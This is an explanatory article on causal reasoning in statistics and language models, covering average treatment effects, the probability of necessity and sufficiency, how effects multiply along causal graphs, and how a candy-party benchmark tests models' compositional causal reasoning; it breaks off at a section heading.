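# Causal reasoning in large language models: average treatment effects and how they combine along causal graphs

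## Causal graphs, interventions and the average treatment effect

Causal reasoning is reasoning about what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a disease, how far a price rise would cut sales, or whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. Statisticians and computer scientists express such questions mathematically. One basic quantity they use is the average treatment effect (ATE), the amount by which an outcome would change, on average, if everyone received a treatment instead of no one. Effects can also form chains. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, its effect on strokes depends on how much it lowers blood pressure and how much that reduction lowers the risk of stroke.

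Researchers use problems of this kind to test large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can answer questions in ordinary language. These problems make good tests because they have a right answer that can be computed, and often a tempting wrong answer that comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause.

### A small causal model

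A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to their effects and no loops. For example, a graph for a hospital might have three yes/no variables: severe illness (S), treatment (X) and recovery (Y). Doctors treat severe cases more often, so an arrow runs from S to X. Severe illness makes recovery less likely, so another runs from S to Y. The treatment may affect recovery, so a third runs from X to Y. Missing arrows matter at least as much, because, as Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics*, an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown strength, while leaving one out is a firm claim that there is no influence.

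A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable, which sets its value from its direct causes and some independent noise. For the hospital the rules could be these:

- S: half the patients are severe, by chance.
- X: a severe patient has an 80% chance of treatment, a mild one 20%.
- Y: draw a number U at random between 0 and 1. The patient recovers if U is below 0.7 − 0.4S + 0.2X, where S and X count as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

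U stands for everything else about the patient that affects recovery. Together, S, X and U determine whether the patient recovers. Under the last rule, the recovery rate for severe patients is 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without, and for mild patients it is 0.9 with treatment and 0.7 without.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside. It replaces the model's rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into X. Under do(X = 1), every patient gets the treatment, severe or not, so the arrow from S to X disappears while the arrows into Y stay. A randomised trial does much the same thing physically by replacing the doctor's judgment with a coin toss.

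Intervening on a variable is different from learning its value. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sum and difference of two dice. If we learn that the sum is 2, the difference must be 0, because both dice must show a one. But if someone intervenes by misreporting the sum as 2, the dice themselves don't change, and the chance of a zero difference is still one in six.

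### The average treatment effect and the observed difference

The definition of the ATE compares two interventions:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

E stands for the mean, which for a yes/no outcome is just the probability of a yes. The observed difference has the same form without the do:

Observed difference = E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]

It compares the people who happened to get the treatment with the people who happened not to. With 1,000 patients who follow the hospital's rules exactly, the records look like this:

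| Patients | Number | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 280 | 0.7 |

The recovery rate was 0.58 among treated patients (290 of 500) and 0.62 among untreated patients (310 of 500). The observed difference is 0.58 − 0.62 = −0.04, so the treatment looks slightly harmful, even though it raises the recovery rate by 0.2 among both severe and mild patients. This happens because four in five treated patients were severe to begin with, compared with one in five untreated patients. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. When the overall comparison points the opposite way from the comparison within every group, the reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

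The remedy is to compare like with like and then average over the whole population. For one confounder S the adjustment formula is:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s)

If everyone were treated, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. If no one were treated, it would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50, so the ATE is +0.2. The observed rates combine the same four recovery rates with different weights. For example, the observed rate among the treated is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58, where 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of severe and mild patients in that group. Adjustment changes only these weights, replacing them with the shares in the whole population, which are 0.5 each.

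In larger graphs, the analyst must decide which variables to adjust for. A set of variables satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion if it contains nothing that X affects, directly or indirectly, and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. When the noise terms are independent of one another, X's direct causes always form such a set, however complicated the rest of the graph is. Adjusting for additional variables can bias the estimate. For example, adjusting for a variable that the treatment changes may remove part of the effect.

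Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this invented population appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The survival rate is 0.74 among those who took the drug and 0.32 among those who did not, an observed difference of about +0.42. But the rate would be 0.25 if everyone had to take the drug and 0.40 if no one could, so the ATE is −0.15.

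### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, or seeing, includes questions such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. The observed difference belongs to this level. Intervention, or doing, includes questions such as whether an aspirin will cure my headache. The ATE belongs to this level. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a past case if one thing had been different, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache or it would have gone away anyway.

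Information from one level does not in general settle questions at a higher one. Suppose that in the hospital example S is instead a complication that the treatment can cause, so the arrow runs from X to S. The hospital's records could be identical, but nothing would confound X and Y, so the ATE would be the observed difference, −0.04. The same 1,000 records support an ATE of +0.2 under one graph and −0.04 under the other, and collecting more records would not show which is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level leave some higher-level question unanswered. An analyst can answer such a question by running an experiment or by assuming a graph. Pearl notes that in a three-variable graph like the hospital's, where an arrow connects every pair, the data cannot test the assumed graph, so the answer depends entirely on that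 graph being right.

Moving from interventions to counterfactuals presents a different obstacle. A trial shows how treated and untreated groups fare, but nobody ever sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, use this to classify quantities. A quantity is interventional if it depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately, and counterfactual if it depends on how the two outcomes are related in the same person. Randomisation alone will not generally reveal a counterfactual quantity.

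### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

One counterfactual quantity matters a good deal in tests of language models. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it, for the same case. Write Y₁ for a patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ for the same patient's outcome without it. Then:

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

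Every patient is of one of four types. Some recover only if treated (the treatment helps them), some recover only if untreated (it harms them), some recover either way, and some do not recover at all. The recovery rate under do(X = 1) is the share helped plus the share who recover either way. Under do(X = 0) it is the share harmed plus, again, the share who recover either way. Subtract one from the other and the common part drops out:

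ATE = share helped − share harmed

The PNS is the share helped. An effect is monotonic if turning the cause on never turns the outcome off, which here means that the treatment harms nobody. The second term is then zero, so the PNS equals the ATE. Tian and Pearl (2013) state this as a theorem in *Probabilities of Causation*. The hospital's rule for recovery is monotonic because treatment only raises the threshold that U must stay below, so its PNS is also 0.2.

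Without monotonicity the two can be far apart. Wu and Wang describe two groups of patients where 40% would survive without treatment and 60% with it, so the average treatment effect is 0.2 in both. The treatment saves 20% of patients and harms no one in the first group, but saves 50% and kills 30% in the second. A trial in each group would give the same result, although the difference could matter to a patient deciding whether to take the treatment.

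The hospital's numbers allow the same ambiguity. If we keep the rule for untreated patients but have treated patients recover when U is *above* 0.1 + 0.4S, all four recovery rates and the ATE stay the same. Yet the treatment now helps 40% of patients and harms 20%, because the people who do well with it are largely not the people who do well without it. When monotonicity is in doubt, Tian and Pearl's bounds still limit the PNS. It is at least the ATE (or zero, if the ATE is negative), and at most the smaller of the recovery rate with treatment and the failure rate without it. The hospital's overall recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.50 give a range of 0.2 to 0.5. Applying the bounds to severe and mild patients separately, then averaging, narrows the range to 0.2 to 0.4, and the original and new rules for U give these two values.

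If monotonicity holds, the recovery rate in the ordinary records must lie between the rates under do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), so a rate outside that range would rule monotonicity out. In the hospital, the recorded rate is 0.60, which lies between 0.50 and 0.70. This does little to establish monotonicity, because the rate falls within the range under both rules for U, and only one of those rules is monotonic.

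The equality between the PNS and the average treatment effect also requires that the causes and the noise together determine every outcome. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) drops this assumption and uses the weaker condition that treatment never lowers the *probability* of the outcome. The paper shows that, under this condition, the average treatment effect is only the lowest value the PNS can take. The equality still holds in ordinary structural causal models, and *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) relies on it to study both quantities in the same framework, with yes/no variables that are easy to turn into word problems.

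### Three abilities

A language model's performance on such problems can depend on whether it works through them before answering. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write out steps before its answer, either by telling it to or by showing it worked examples, which is the version *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) describes. A reasoning model needs no such prompt because its developers have trained it to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

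"Causal reasoning" covers at least three tasks one might give either kind of model. One is to calculate a single effect, as in the hospital example. The model has to recognise that the question is about an intervention, find the confounder, choose the weights and do the arithmetic. An answer of −0.04 would suggest a causal mistake, while 0.19 would more likely come from an arithmetic error.

Combining effects is a separate task, in which the model is given the effects for the parts of a graph and must work out the effect of the first cause on the final outcome. Under suitable conditions, this only requires multiplying them. Maasch and colleagues call this inductive compositional causal reasoning. Their deductive counterpart is splitting, in which the model is given the total effect and the effects for all the parts but one, and must work out the missing one. Dividing a total effect into direct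 and indirect effects is a related task.

A model that succeeds at one of these may fail at another. It could multiply two effects correctly after getting both of them wrong, or calculate each effect in a chain from that effect's own table of probabilities without ever using the fact that the effects must be consistent with each other.

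## How effects combine along a graph

If the drug in the earlier example prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, multiplying its effect on blood pressure by the effect of blood pressure on strokes often gives its effect on strokes, without another trial. Whether this works depends on the shape of the graph, how many values the middle variable can take, and whether the quantity is an average treatment effect or a PNS.

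The effect across one part of a graph is a local effect, and the effect of the first cause on the final outcome is the global effect. Composition combines local effects into the global effect, and decomposition recovers a missing local effect from the global effect and the other local effects.

### Linear models

In a linear model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The weight on an arrow is its coefficient, the amount the effect changes when that cause rises by one unit and the other direct causes stay fixed. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give a small example without noise:

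- X₂ = 2X₁
- X₃ = 3X₁
- Y = 5X₁ + X₂ + X₃

Raising X₁ from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 10. The path through X₂ contributes 2 × 1 = 2, the path through X₃ contributes 3 × 1 = 3, and the direct arrow contributes 5. The general rule is to multiply the coefficients along each path and add the results. Splitting a total effect into a direct and an indirect part is the simplest case of this addition.

The rule comes from path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed around 1918. In *Statistical Methods in Biology*, Wright measures every variable in standard deviations and splits the correlation between two variables into a sum of products, one for each path connecting them, including paths through a common cause. An average treatment effect includes only the paths that follow the arrows from cause to outcome, because intervening on the cause removes the arrows pointing to it.

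Maasch and colleagues work through a larger example, in which every coefficient is 1.5. It has two blocks:

- From X₁ to X₃, there is one path through X₂ and one through X₅.
- From X₃ to Y, there is one path through X₄ and one through X₆.

Every path from X₁ to Y passes through X₃, so X₃ is a cutpoint, a variable whose removal disconnects the graph. Each block has two paths, and each path contributes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the effect across each block is 4.5. The four complete paths from X₁ to Y each contribute 1.5⁴ = 5.0625, for a global effect of 20.25. Multiplying the two block effects also gives 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. The two calculations agree because every complete path joins one path through the first block to one through the second, so multiplying the two block sums gives the sum of the four path products.

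Adding an arrow from X₅ to X₆ creates the path X₁ → X₅ → X₆ → Y, which bypasses X₃. This path contributes 1.5³ = 3.375, raising the global effect to 23.625. X₃ is no longer a cutpoint, so the product 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 gives only the part of the effect that runs through X₃.

The new arrow also makes X₅ a confounder of X₃ and Y, so estimating the effect of X₃ on Y from data requires adjusting for X₅. If all the noise terms are standard normal, as in the simulation Maasch and colleagues ran, a regression of Y on X₃ alone gives about 5.22 instead of 4.5. Multiplying that by the first block's 4.5 gives 23.49, which is within 1% of the true global effect, because the errors from omitting the adjustment and the bypass almost cancel. A nearly correct global effect is therefore weak evidence that the local effects or the graph are correct.

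### Yes/no cutpoints

Maasch and colleagues caution that average treatment effects are not guaranteed to multiply in nonlinear models. But if the cutpoint is a yes/no variable and nothing confounds it with the outcome, the effects multiply exactly, even when the rules are nonlinear.

Call the cause X, the cutpoint M and the outcome Y. Since X affects Y only through M, the mean outcome under an intervention on X is a weighted average of the mean outcomes with M off and with M on:

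E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[Y | do(M = 0)] + P(M = 1 | do(X = x)) × (E[Y | do(M = 1)] − E[Y | do(M = 0)])

Write this out for x = 1 and for x = 0, and subtract. The first term cancels, which leaves:

ATE(X→Y) = ATE(X→M) × ATE(M→Y)

Suppose the drug raises the chance of normal blood pressure from 0.3 to 0.8, and normal blood pressure raises the chance of avoiding a stroke from 0.7 to 0.9. With the drug, the chance of avoiding a stroke is 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.86. Without it, the chance is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The difference is 0.10, the product of the two local effects, 0.5 and 0.2.

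*The Probability of Causation* (2017) uses the same weighted average for a yes/no variable that carries an entire effect, and notes that the data on the two links could come from separate experiments. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) states the product rule as a theorem for a chain of yes/no variables of any length, with no confounding at any step.

The proof holds whatever happens inside a block. There may be many paths between X and M, with complicated rules along them, but the effect of X on M is a single number. Adding up the contributions of separate paths inside a block, however, requires linear rules. Suppose X switches on both A and B, and Y comes on only if both are on. Turning X on changes Y from 0 to 1. But if only one of the two paths carried the change, Y would stay at 0, so the separate contributions add up to 0. If Y instead comes on when either A or B is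 on, each path is enough by itself, and the contributions add up to 2.

Singal and Michailidis propose a way to divide an effect among the arrows when the rules are nonlinear. They treat the effect as a flow that enters and leaves each intermediate variable in equal amounts, so the shares always add up to the total. In linear models, their method gives the same answer as Wright's path coefficients. The flows differ from local effects. In the linear example without the bypass, the flow into and out of X₃ is 20.25, while the effect across each block is 4.5. Multiplying local effects is a way to find the global effect, which is already known when the flows are calculated.

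The product rule can fail if some patients respond more strongly than others at both links. Suppose a trait S influences both M and Y, so that each link has an effect of 0.8 in half the patients and 0.2 in the other half. Each link's average effect is 0.5, so the product rule gives 0.25. But the true global effect is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the first half and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the second, which averages 0.34. Adjusting for S gives the right average for each link, but their product is still wrong. Getting the true effect requires multiplying the effects within each group and then averaging over the groups. Maasch and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the first cause be the only variable in the graph with no arrows into it. They also require a single final outcome, at least one cutpoint and no unobserved confounders.

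### A cutpoint with three values

The rule can fail when the intermediate variable has three values instead of two. Suppose a vaccine raises everyone's antibody level M from 0 (none) to 1 (low), but a person is protected only at level 2 (high). The vaccine's effect on the antibody level is 1. Going from level 0 to level 2 takes a person from unprotected to protected, an average gain of 0.5 per level. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.5, but the vaccine's true effect on protection is 0 because it brings nobody to level 2.

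The earlier proof had only one step to consider, from M = 0 to M = 1. Now there are two, and each needs its own product:

ATE(X→Y) = change in P(M ≥ 1) × gain in Y from level 0 to 1 + change in P(M ≥ 2) × gain in Y from level 1 to 2

For the vaccine, this is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, because the vaccine moves people up the first step and only the second step matters for protection. Multiplying can also underestimate an effect. If everyone starts at level 1, and a treatment raises half of them to level 2 and lowers the other half to level 0, the average level does not change, so multiplying would give 0. But the treatment protects half the population.

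The formula also shows why linear models avoid this problem, however many values M has. The gain in Y is the same at every step, so only the change in the average of M matters.

### The PNS and monotonic effects

The PNS follows a similar rule if the effects are also monotonic. Maasch and colleagues prove that in the graphs they study, the PNS of the first cause for the final outcome is then the product of the blocks' PNS values. Adjacent blocks can also count as one, so in a chain X → C → D → Y, for example, the global PNS equals the PNS from X to D times the PNS from D to Y.

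For yes/no variables, there is a short proof that the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) multiplies across a cutpoint when the effects are monotonic. Tian and Pearl showed that the PNS of a monotonic effect equals its average treatment effect, and average treatment effects multiply across a yes/no cutpoint. A longer proof, closer to the one in the paper, shows what happens when an effect is not monotonic.

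Take a chain X → M → Y of yes/no variables. In any one patient, a link can do one of three things. It can copy its cause (M is on if X is on, and off if X is off), reverse it, or ignore it. The PNS of a link is the share of patients in whom it copies. Call this share c₁ for the first link and c₂ for the second, and call the shares in whom the links reverse r₁ and r₂. The whole chain copies X if both links copy, but also if both links reverse, because two reversals cancel out:

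PNS(X→Y) = c₁c₂ + r₁r₂

If both links are monotonic, neither ever reverses. Then r₁ and r₂ are zero, and the PNS values multiply.

Suppose instead that each link copies its cause half the time and reverses it half the time. Each link has a PNS of 0.5, so multiplying gives 0.25. But both links copy in a quarter of cases and both reverse in another quarter, so the PNS of the chain is 0.5. The average treatment effects still multiply, since each link's effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and so is the chain's.

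The theorem as stated requires only that Y be monotonic in X, but the proof assumes that every link is monotonic. The difference matters if both links always work in reverse, as when a drug removes blood clots (M) and clots prevent recovery. The drug can only help, so its effect on recovery is monotonic. But the drug never causes a clot and a clot never causes recovery, so each link has a PNS of zero, and multiplying them gives zero even though the drug works. Redefining M as the absence of a clot fixes this, because the drug then causes M and M causes recovery.

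Multiplying the shares also assumes that how a patient's M responds to X is unrelated to how their Y responds to M. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) includes this independence in its definition of a chain without confounding. Suppose instead that a single coin toss decides whether both links copy or both reverse. Y then always matches X, so the chain has a PNS of 1 and an average treatment effect of 1. But each link has a PNS of 0.5 and an average treatment effect of 0, so multiplying along the chain wrongly gives a PNS of 0.25 and an average treatment effect of 0.

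When monotonicity is in doubt, knowing the links can still narrow the range of possible PNS values. Suppose each of the two links raises the chance of the next variable from 0.6 to 0.9. Over the whole chain, X then raises the chance of Y from 0.78 to 0.87, and Tian and Pearl's bounds put the PNS between 0.09 and 0.22. For a single link, the same bounds give a PNS of at most 0.4, in which case the link has the opposite effect in 10% of patients. The PNS of the chain is therefore at most 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17.

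### Necessity and sufficiency separately

Tian and Pearl also study two related quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For example, a court might ask how likely it is that a worker's illness would not have occurred without exposure to a chemical. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

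Neither of these multiplies along a chain, even when every link is monotonic and there is no confounding. In the two chains below, the second link is the same. Y copies M in half the cases and occurs regardless of M in the other half, so this link has a PN of 0.5. The first link also has a PN of 0.5 in both chains, but M is common in one and rare in the other.

| | M copies X | M occurs regardless | M never occurs | PN of first link | PN of chain |
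|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| M rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/12 |

The PN of the second link describes only cases where M occurred. The PN of the chain describes all cases where X and Y occurred, including those where M did not. When M is rare, most of those cases had Y for reasons that have nothing to do with M or X, so X was less often necessary. Maasch and colleagues derive the exact relationship, writing 1 for the first link and 2 for the second:

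1/PN(X→Y) = 1/(PN₁ × PN₂) + (1/PS₁ − 1) × (1/PN₂ − 1)

With M common, PS₁ is 1, the last term disappears, and the PN values multiply. With M rare, PS₁ is 1/9, and the formula gives 4 + 8 = 12. The formula for the PS of the chain likewise includes the PN of the first link. Knowing both PN and PS for every link is enough to calculate both for the chain, but knowing only one of them is not. The PNS is much easier to use in a test because it needs only one number per block.

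### Working backwards by division

If effects multiply, a missing local effect is the global effect divided by the other local effects. In the blood pressure example, the drug raises the chance of avoiding a stroke by 0.10 and the chance of normal blood pressure by 0.5, so the effect of normal blood pressure on avoiding a stroke is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2. Any part of the global effect that bypasses the cutpoint must be subtracted before dividing. In the linear example with the bypass, the missing effect is (23.625 − 3.375) / 4.5 = 4.5. Skipping the subtraction would incorrectly give 23.625 / 4.5 = 5.25.

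Wright was already using division in this way, although with correlations, to analyse intelligence tests that Burks had given to about 200 adopted children and about 100 children living with their own parents. Among the adopted children, the correlation with the child's score was 0.23 for the adoptive parents' scores and 0.29 for a grade of the home environment. If the parents' scores are related to the child's only through the home, 0.23 must be 0.29 times the correlation between the parents' scores and the home. That correlation is then 0.23/0.29, or 0.79. Wright did not have this correlation for the adoptive families, but in the other families it was 0.86, and he took the similarity as a sign that the adoptive parents had no influence except through the home environment.

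The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because many quite different values would also have been compatible with Wright's data. With about 200 children, a correlation of 0.23 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so one standard error either side gives a range of 0.16 to 0.30. Dividing that range by 0.29, and ignoring the uncertainty in the 0.29 itself, gives 0.55 to 1.03, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

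Dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the global effect. In the blood pressure example, overestimating the global effect by 0.01 gives 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22, close to the true 0.2. But suppose the drug raises the chance of normal blood pressure by only 0.05, making the true global effect 0.01. The same overestimate then gives 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, twice the true value. Errors in the divisor can be worse. Even with the correct global effect, estimating the drug's effect on blood pressure as −0.01 instead of 0.05 gives 0.01 / −0.01 = −1. And if the drug has no effect on blood pressure, the global effect is zero whatever effect blood pressure has on strokes, so the second link can't be calculated by division.

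If a global effect is 10% too high, the answer is 10% too high, whatever the divisor. Rounding and sampling errors usually do not shrink along with the effect, so small divisors magnify them. Percentage errors build up when local effects are multiplied. If each of three local effects is 10% too high, their product is 33% too high.

Division can also recover only one missing effect at a time. If two links in a chain are unknown, the global effect determines their product but not their individual values. Wright faced a more complicated version of this problem for the children living with their own parents, with five unknown coefficients and only four equations. He could solve for them only by assuming that the home environment had a similar effect in both groups and borrowing a fifth equation from the adopted children.

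## How the composition test works

Maasch and colleagues turned the multiplication rule for the PNS into a test for language models. They ask a model thousands of yes/no questions about guests at a fictional party and calculate the effects its answers imply. They never ask the model to estimate an effect or multiply two effects together. If the answers are right, the first guest's effect on the last should match the product of the effects in between, apart from chance variation in the sample.

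### Calculating effects from yes/no answers

The method comes from González and Nori, who used language models to simulate data. One of their problems uses the rule that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. For every number from 1 to 400, they asked a model whether the number was divisible by 6, then asked again under the opposite assumption about whether it was divisible by 3. For example, 10 is not divisible by 6, but because it is even, the rule implies that it would be if it were divisible by 3.

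The correct answers give the true probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS). If the 66 numbers divisible by 6 were not divisible by 3, none of them would be divisible by 6, so the PN is 1. Another 267 numbers are not divisible by 3. The 134 even ones would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3, so the PS is 134/267, or about 0.50. The answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505.

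This was the best result. González and Nori also tested GPT-2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and gave all three models two harder problems. Only GPT-4's estimates for divisibility by 6 overlapped the true values. GPT-3.5-turbo made almost no mistakes on the direct divisibility questions but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong.

Small error rates can also distort the estimates badly. When González and Nori randomly changed 5% of the correct counterfactual answers, the estimated PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. A rough calculation explains the drop. Only 16.5% of the numbers are divisible by 6, so if 5% of the answers about numbers imagined not to be divisible by 3 wrongly become yes, the estimate falls to (0.165 − 0.05) / 0.165, or about 0.70. With 20% wrong, the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for a probability.

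### The candy party

González and Nori had also written a problem about three people sharing 20 candies. Maasch and colleagues expanded the party to eight guests and changed the rules. Each guest is happy if they get at least seven candies, and all but Xinyu can also be happy because of someone else:

| Guest | Also happy if any of these guests is happy |
|---|---|
| Xinyu (X) | – |
| Ara (A) | Xinyu |
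| Becca (B) | Xinyu |
| Celine (C) | Xinyu, Ara, Becca |
| Daphne (D) | Celine |
| Emma (E) | Daphne |
| Fox (F) | Daphne, Emma |
| Yasmin (Y) | Emma, Fox |

These rules describe a causal graph with an arrow from each guest in the right-hand column to the guest on the left. The candies act as the independent noise.

Each prompt lists the rules and how many candies each guest received, then asks whether one guest is happy. A second version of the prompt adds an intervention, such as supposing that Xinyu is unhappy regardless of the candies.

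In one of the printed prompts, Xinyu gets 10 candies and Becca gets 8, while everyone else gets 5 or fewer. Xinyu is happy, and happiness spreads from guest to guest until it reaches Yasmin. If Xinyu were unhappy, Yasmin would still be happy, because Becca's candies are enough to start the same process. If Becca had only 6 candies, Yasmin's happiness would depend entirely on Xinyu's.

The researchers ask both versions of the question for each set of candies. In the printed examples, the intervention always reverses what would otherwise have happened to the guest in question, so the two answers cover the cause both on and off. Over many sets of candies, the estimate is:

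Estimated PNS = share of yes answers with the cause on − share of yes answers with the cause off

Strictly speaking, this is the average treatment effect that the answers imply. For some set of candies, a model's answers might wrongly imply that Xinyu's happiness makes Yasmin unhappy, and that mistake would cancel out a case where Xinyu's happiness makes Yasmin happy. The true PNS and ATE are equal because the party's rules are monotonic.

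The wording of the prompts may affect the results. Every question ends with an instruction to be as concise as possible, which could discourage the model from working through the steps. The chain-of-thought prompt adds two worked examples. In the one that Maasch and colleagues print, both examples are about Becca, who is only one arrow away from Xinyu, whereas Yasmin is at least four arrows away.

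### Reducing the party to a chain

Every path from Xinyu to Yasmin passes through Celine and then Daphne, so these two are cutpoints, and they divide the graph into three blocks. The first runs from Xinyu to Celine and includes Ara and Becca, the second is the single arrow from Celine to Daphne, and the third runs from Daphne to Yasmin and includes Emma and Fox.

Maasch and colleagues reduce the graph to the chain X → C → D → Y, then add an arrow between every pair that is not already connected. The result, which they call a commutative cut tree, has six arrows. Each stands for the PNS of one guest for another, including everything that happens through the guests in between. The test uses all six, along with three products:

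- **Global effect:** X→Y.
- **Local effects:** X→C, X→D, C→D, C→Y and D→Y.
- **Products:** (X→C) × (C→Y), (X→D) × (D→Y), and (X→C) × (C→D) × (D→Y).

Each of the three products follows a different route from X to Y, and each should equal the global effect. A fourth route goes directly from X to Y. A route can stop at a cutpoint or skip it, so each additional cutpoint doubles the number of routes. Two cutpoints give four routes, and nine give 512.

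Most of those routes take almost no computation to check, because the researchers only multiply estimates they already have. Asking the model about each pair of guests takes far more, but the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of routes, and nine cutpoints give only 55 pairs.

The model does not do this multiplication itself. It would pass if it answered every question correctly, even without knowing the product rule, and might fail despite being able to recite it. The test mainly measures whether a model can follow a chain of dependencies through a text as accurately over long distances as over short ones. The prompt never directly links Xinyu to Yasmin, so a model can't answer by finding a sentence about the two of them.

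The test also covers only composition. Maasch and colleagues tried decomposition on simulated data, but did not ask language models to do it.

### The true values

The true values follow from the party's rules. Yasmin is always happy if Xinyu is happy, and otherwise she is unhappy only when none of the other seven guests gets enough candies. The PNS of X for Y is therefore the probability that all seven get too few candies. The same reasoning works for every other pair, counting only the guests after the cause, up to and including the effect.

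Suppose each guest has a 40% chance of getting enough candies, and so a 60% chance of falling short:

| Effect | Guests who must all fall short | True PNS |
|---|---|---|
| C→D | D | 0.6 |
| X→C | A, B, C | 0.6³ = 0.216 |
| D→Y | E, F, Y | 0.6³ = 0.216 |
| X→D | A, B, C, D | 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.130 |
| C→Y | D, E, F, Y | 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.130 |
| X→Y | A, B, C, D, E, F, Y | 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028 |

Multiplying the three blocks gives 0.216 × 0.6 × 0.216, which is also 0.028.

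The 40% figure is inferred from the prompts and conflicts with the paper's formula. Maasch and colleagues state that each guest has a 70% chance of getting enough candies, which they calculate as 0.1 times the threshold of seven. But the candy counts in their printed prompts all lie between 1 and 10. If each count in that range is equally likely, the chance of getting at least seven is 40%, and 70% is the chance of getting *at most* seven.

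The prompts fit a 40% chance much better than a 70% chance. Across the six different sets of candies printed with a threshold of seven, 16 of the 48 counts reach it. A 40% chance would give about 19 on average, and a 70% chance about 34. Most of these prompts were chosen to illustrate mistakes, so they are not a random sample, but the difference is large. A 70% chance would also make the global effect 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002, so in 1,000 sets of candies Xinyu would most likely never make a difference to Yasmin.

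### Scoring the answers

For each of the six pairs, Maasch and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of candies and asked both versions of the question about each set. They collected five replies to every question, or 10,000 per pair. Another language model, Meta's Llama 3, converted each reply to true or false.

To produce one estimate of the PNS, they randomly picked one of the five replies to each question and applied the formula above. They repeated this 1,000 times, which gave 1,000 estimates for each pair. They then measured the relative absolute error (RAE) of each estimate:

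RAE = |true value − estimate| / true value

A model meets the test's standard for external validity on a quantity if at least 90% of its 1,000 estimates have an RAE of 0.1 or less, meaning they are within 10% of the true value. It is called near-valid if at least 75% of its estimates are that accurate. The 0.1 threshold was chosen before the results were analysed.

For internal consistency, they compare each product with the model's own direct estimate of the global effect, again allowing a difference of 10%. This comparison does not require knowing the true value. Together, the two standards give four profiles:

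| Profile | Do the products match the true value? | Do the products match the model's direct estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-consistent | Yes | Yes |
| Valid-inconsistent | Yes | No |
| Invalid-consistent | No | Yes |
| Invalid-inconsistent | No | No |

A valid-inconsistent model may get the local effects right but answer incorrectly when asked directly about Xinyu and Yasmin. The label "valid" can therefore be misleading, because it describes the products and not all of the model's answers. This combination would be impossible in a true/false logic problem, where two correct answers must agree.

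An invalid-consistent model could be reasoning correctly from a misreading. Suppose a model takes "at least seven candies" to mean "more than seven" and makes no other mistakes. Each guest then has a 70% chance of falling short instead of 60%. The model's answers would imply block effects of 0.343, 0.7 and 0.343, and a global effect of 0.082. The global effect matches the product of the block effects, but it is almost three times the true value. A score based only on external validity would not distinguish this model from one whose answers were inconsistent with each other.

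The 1,000 estimates all reuse the same 10,000 replies, so they are not independent tests. They differ only when the model gives different replies to the same question. If a model always gave the same reply to a given question, its 1,000 estimates would be identical, and either all of them would pass or none would. Whether a model meets the 90% rule is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a new set of candies.

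### How errors affect the score

The calculations in this part do not come from the paper. They use the true values for a 40% chance of getting enough candies.

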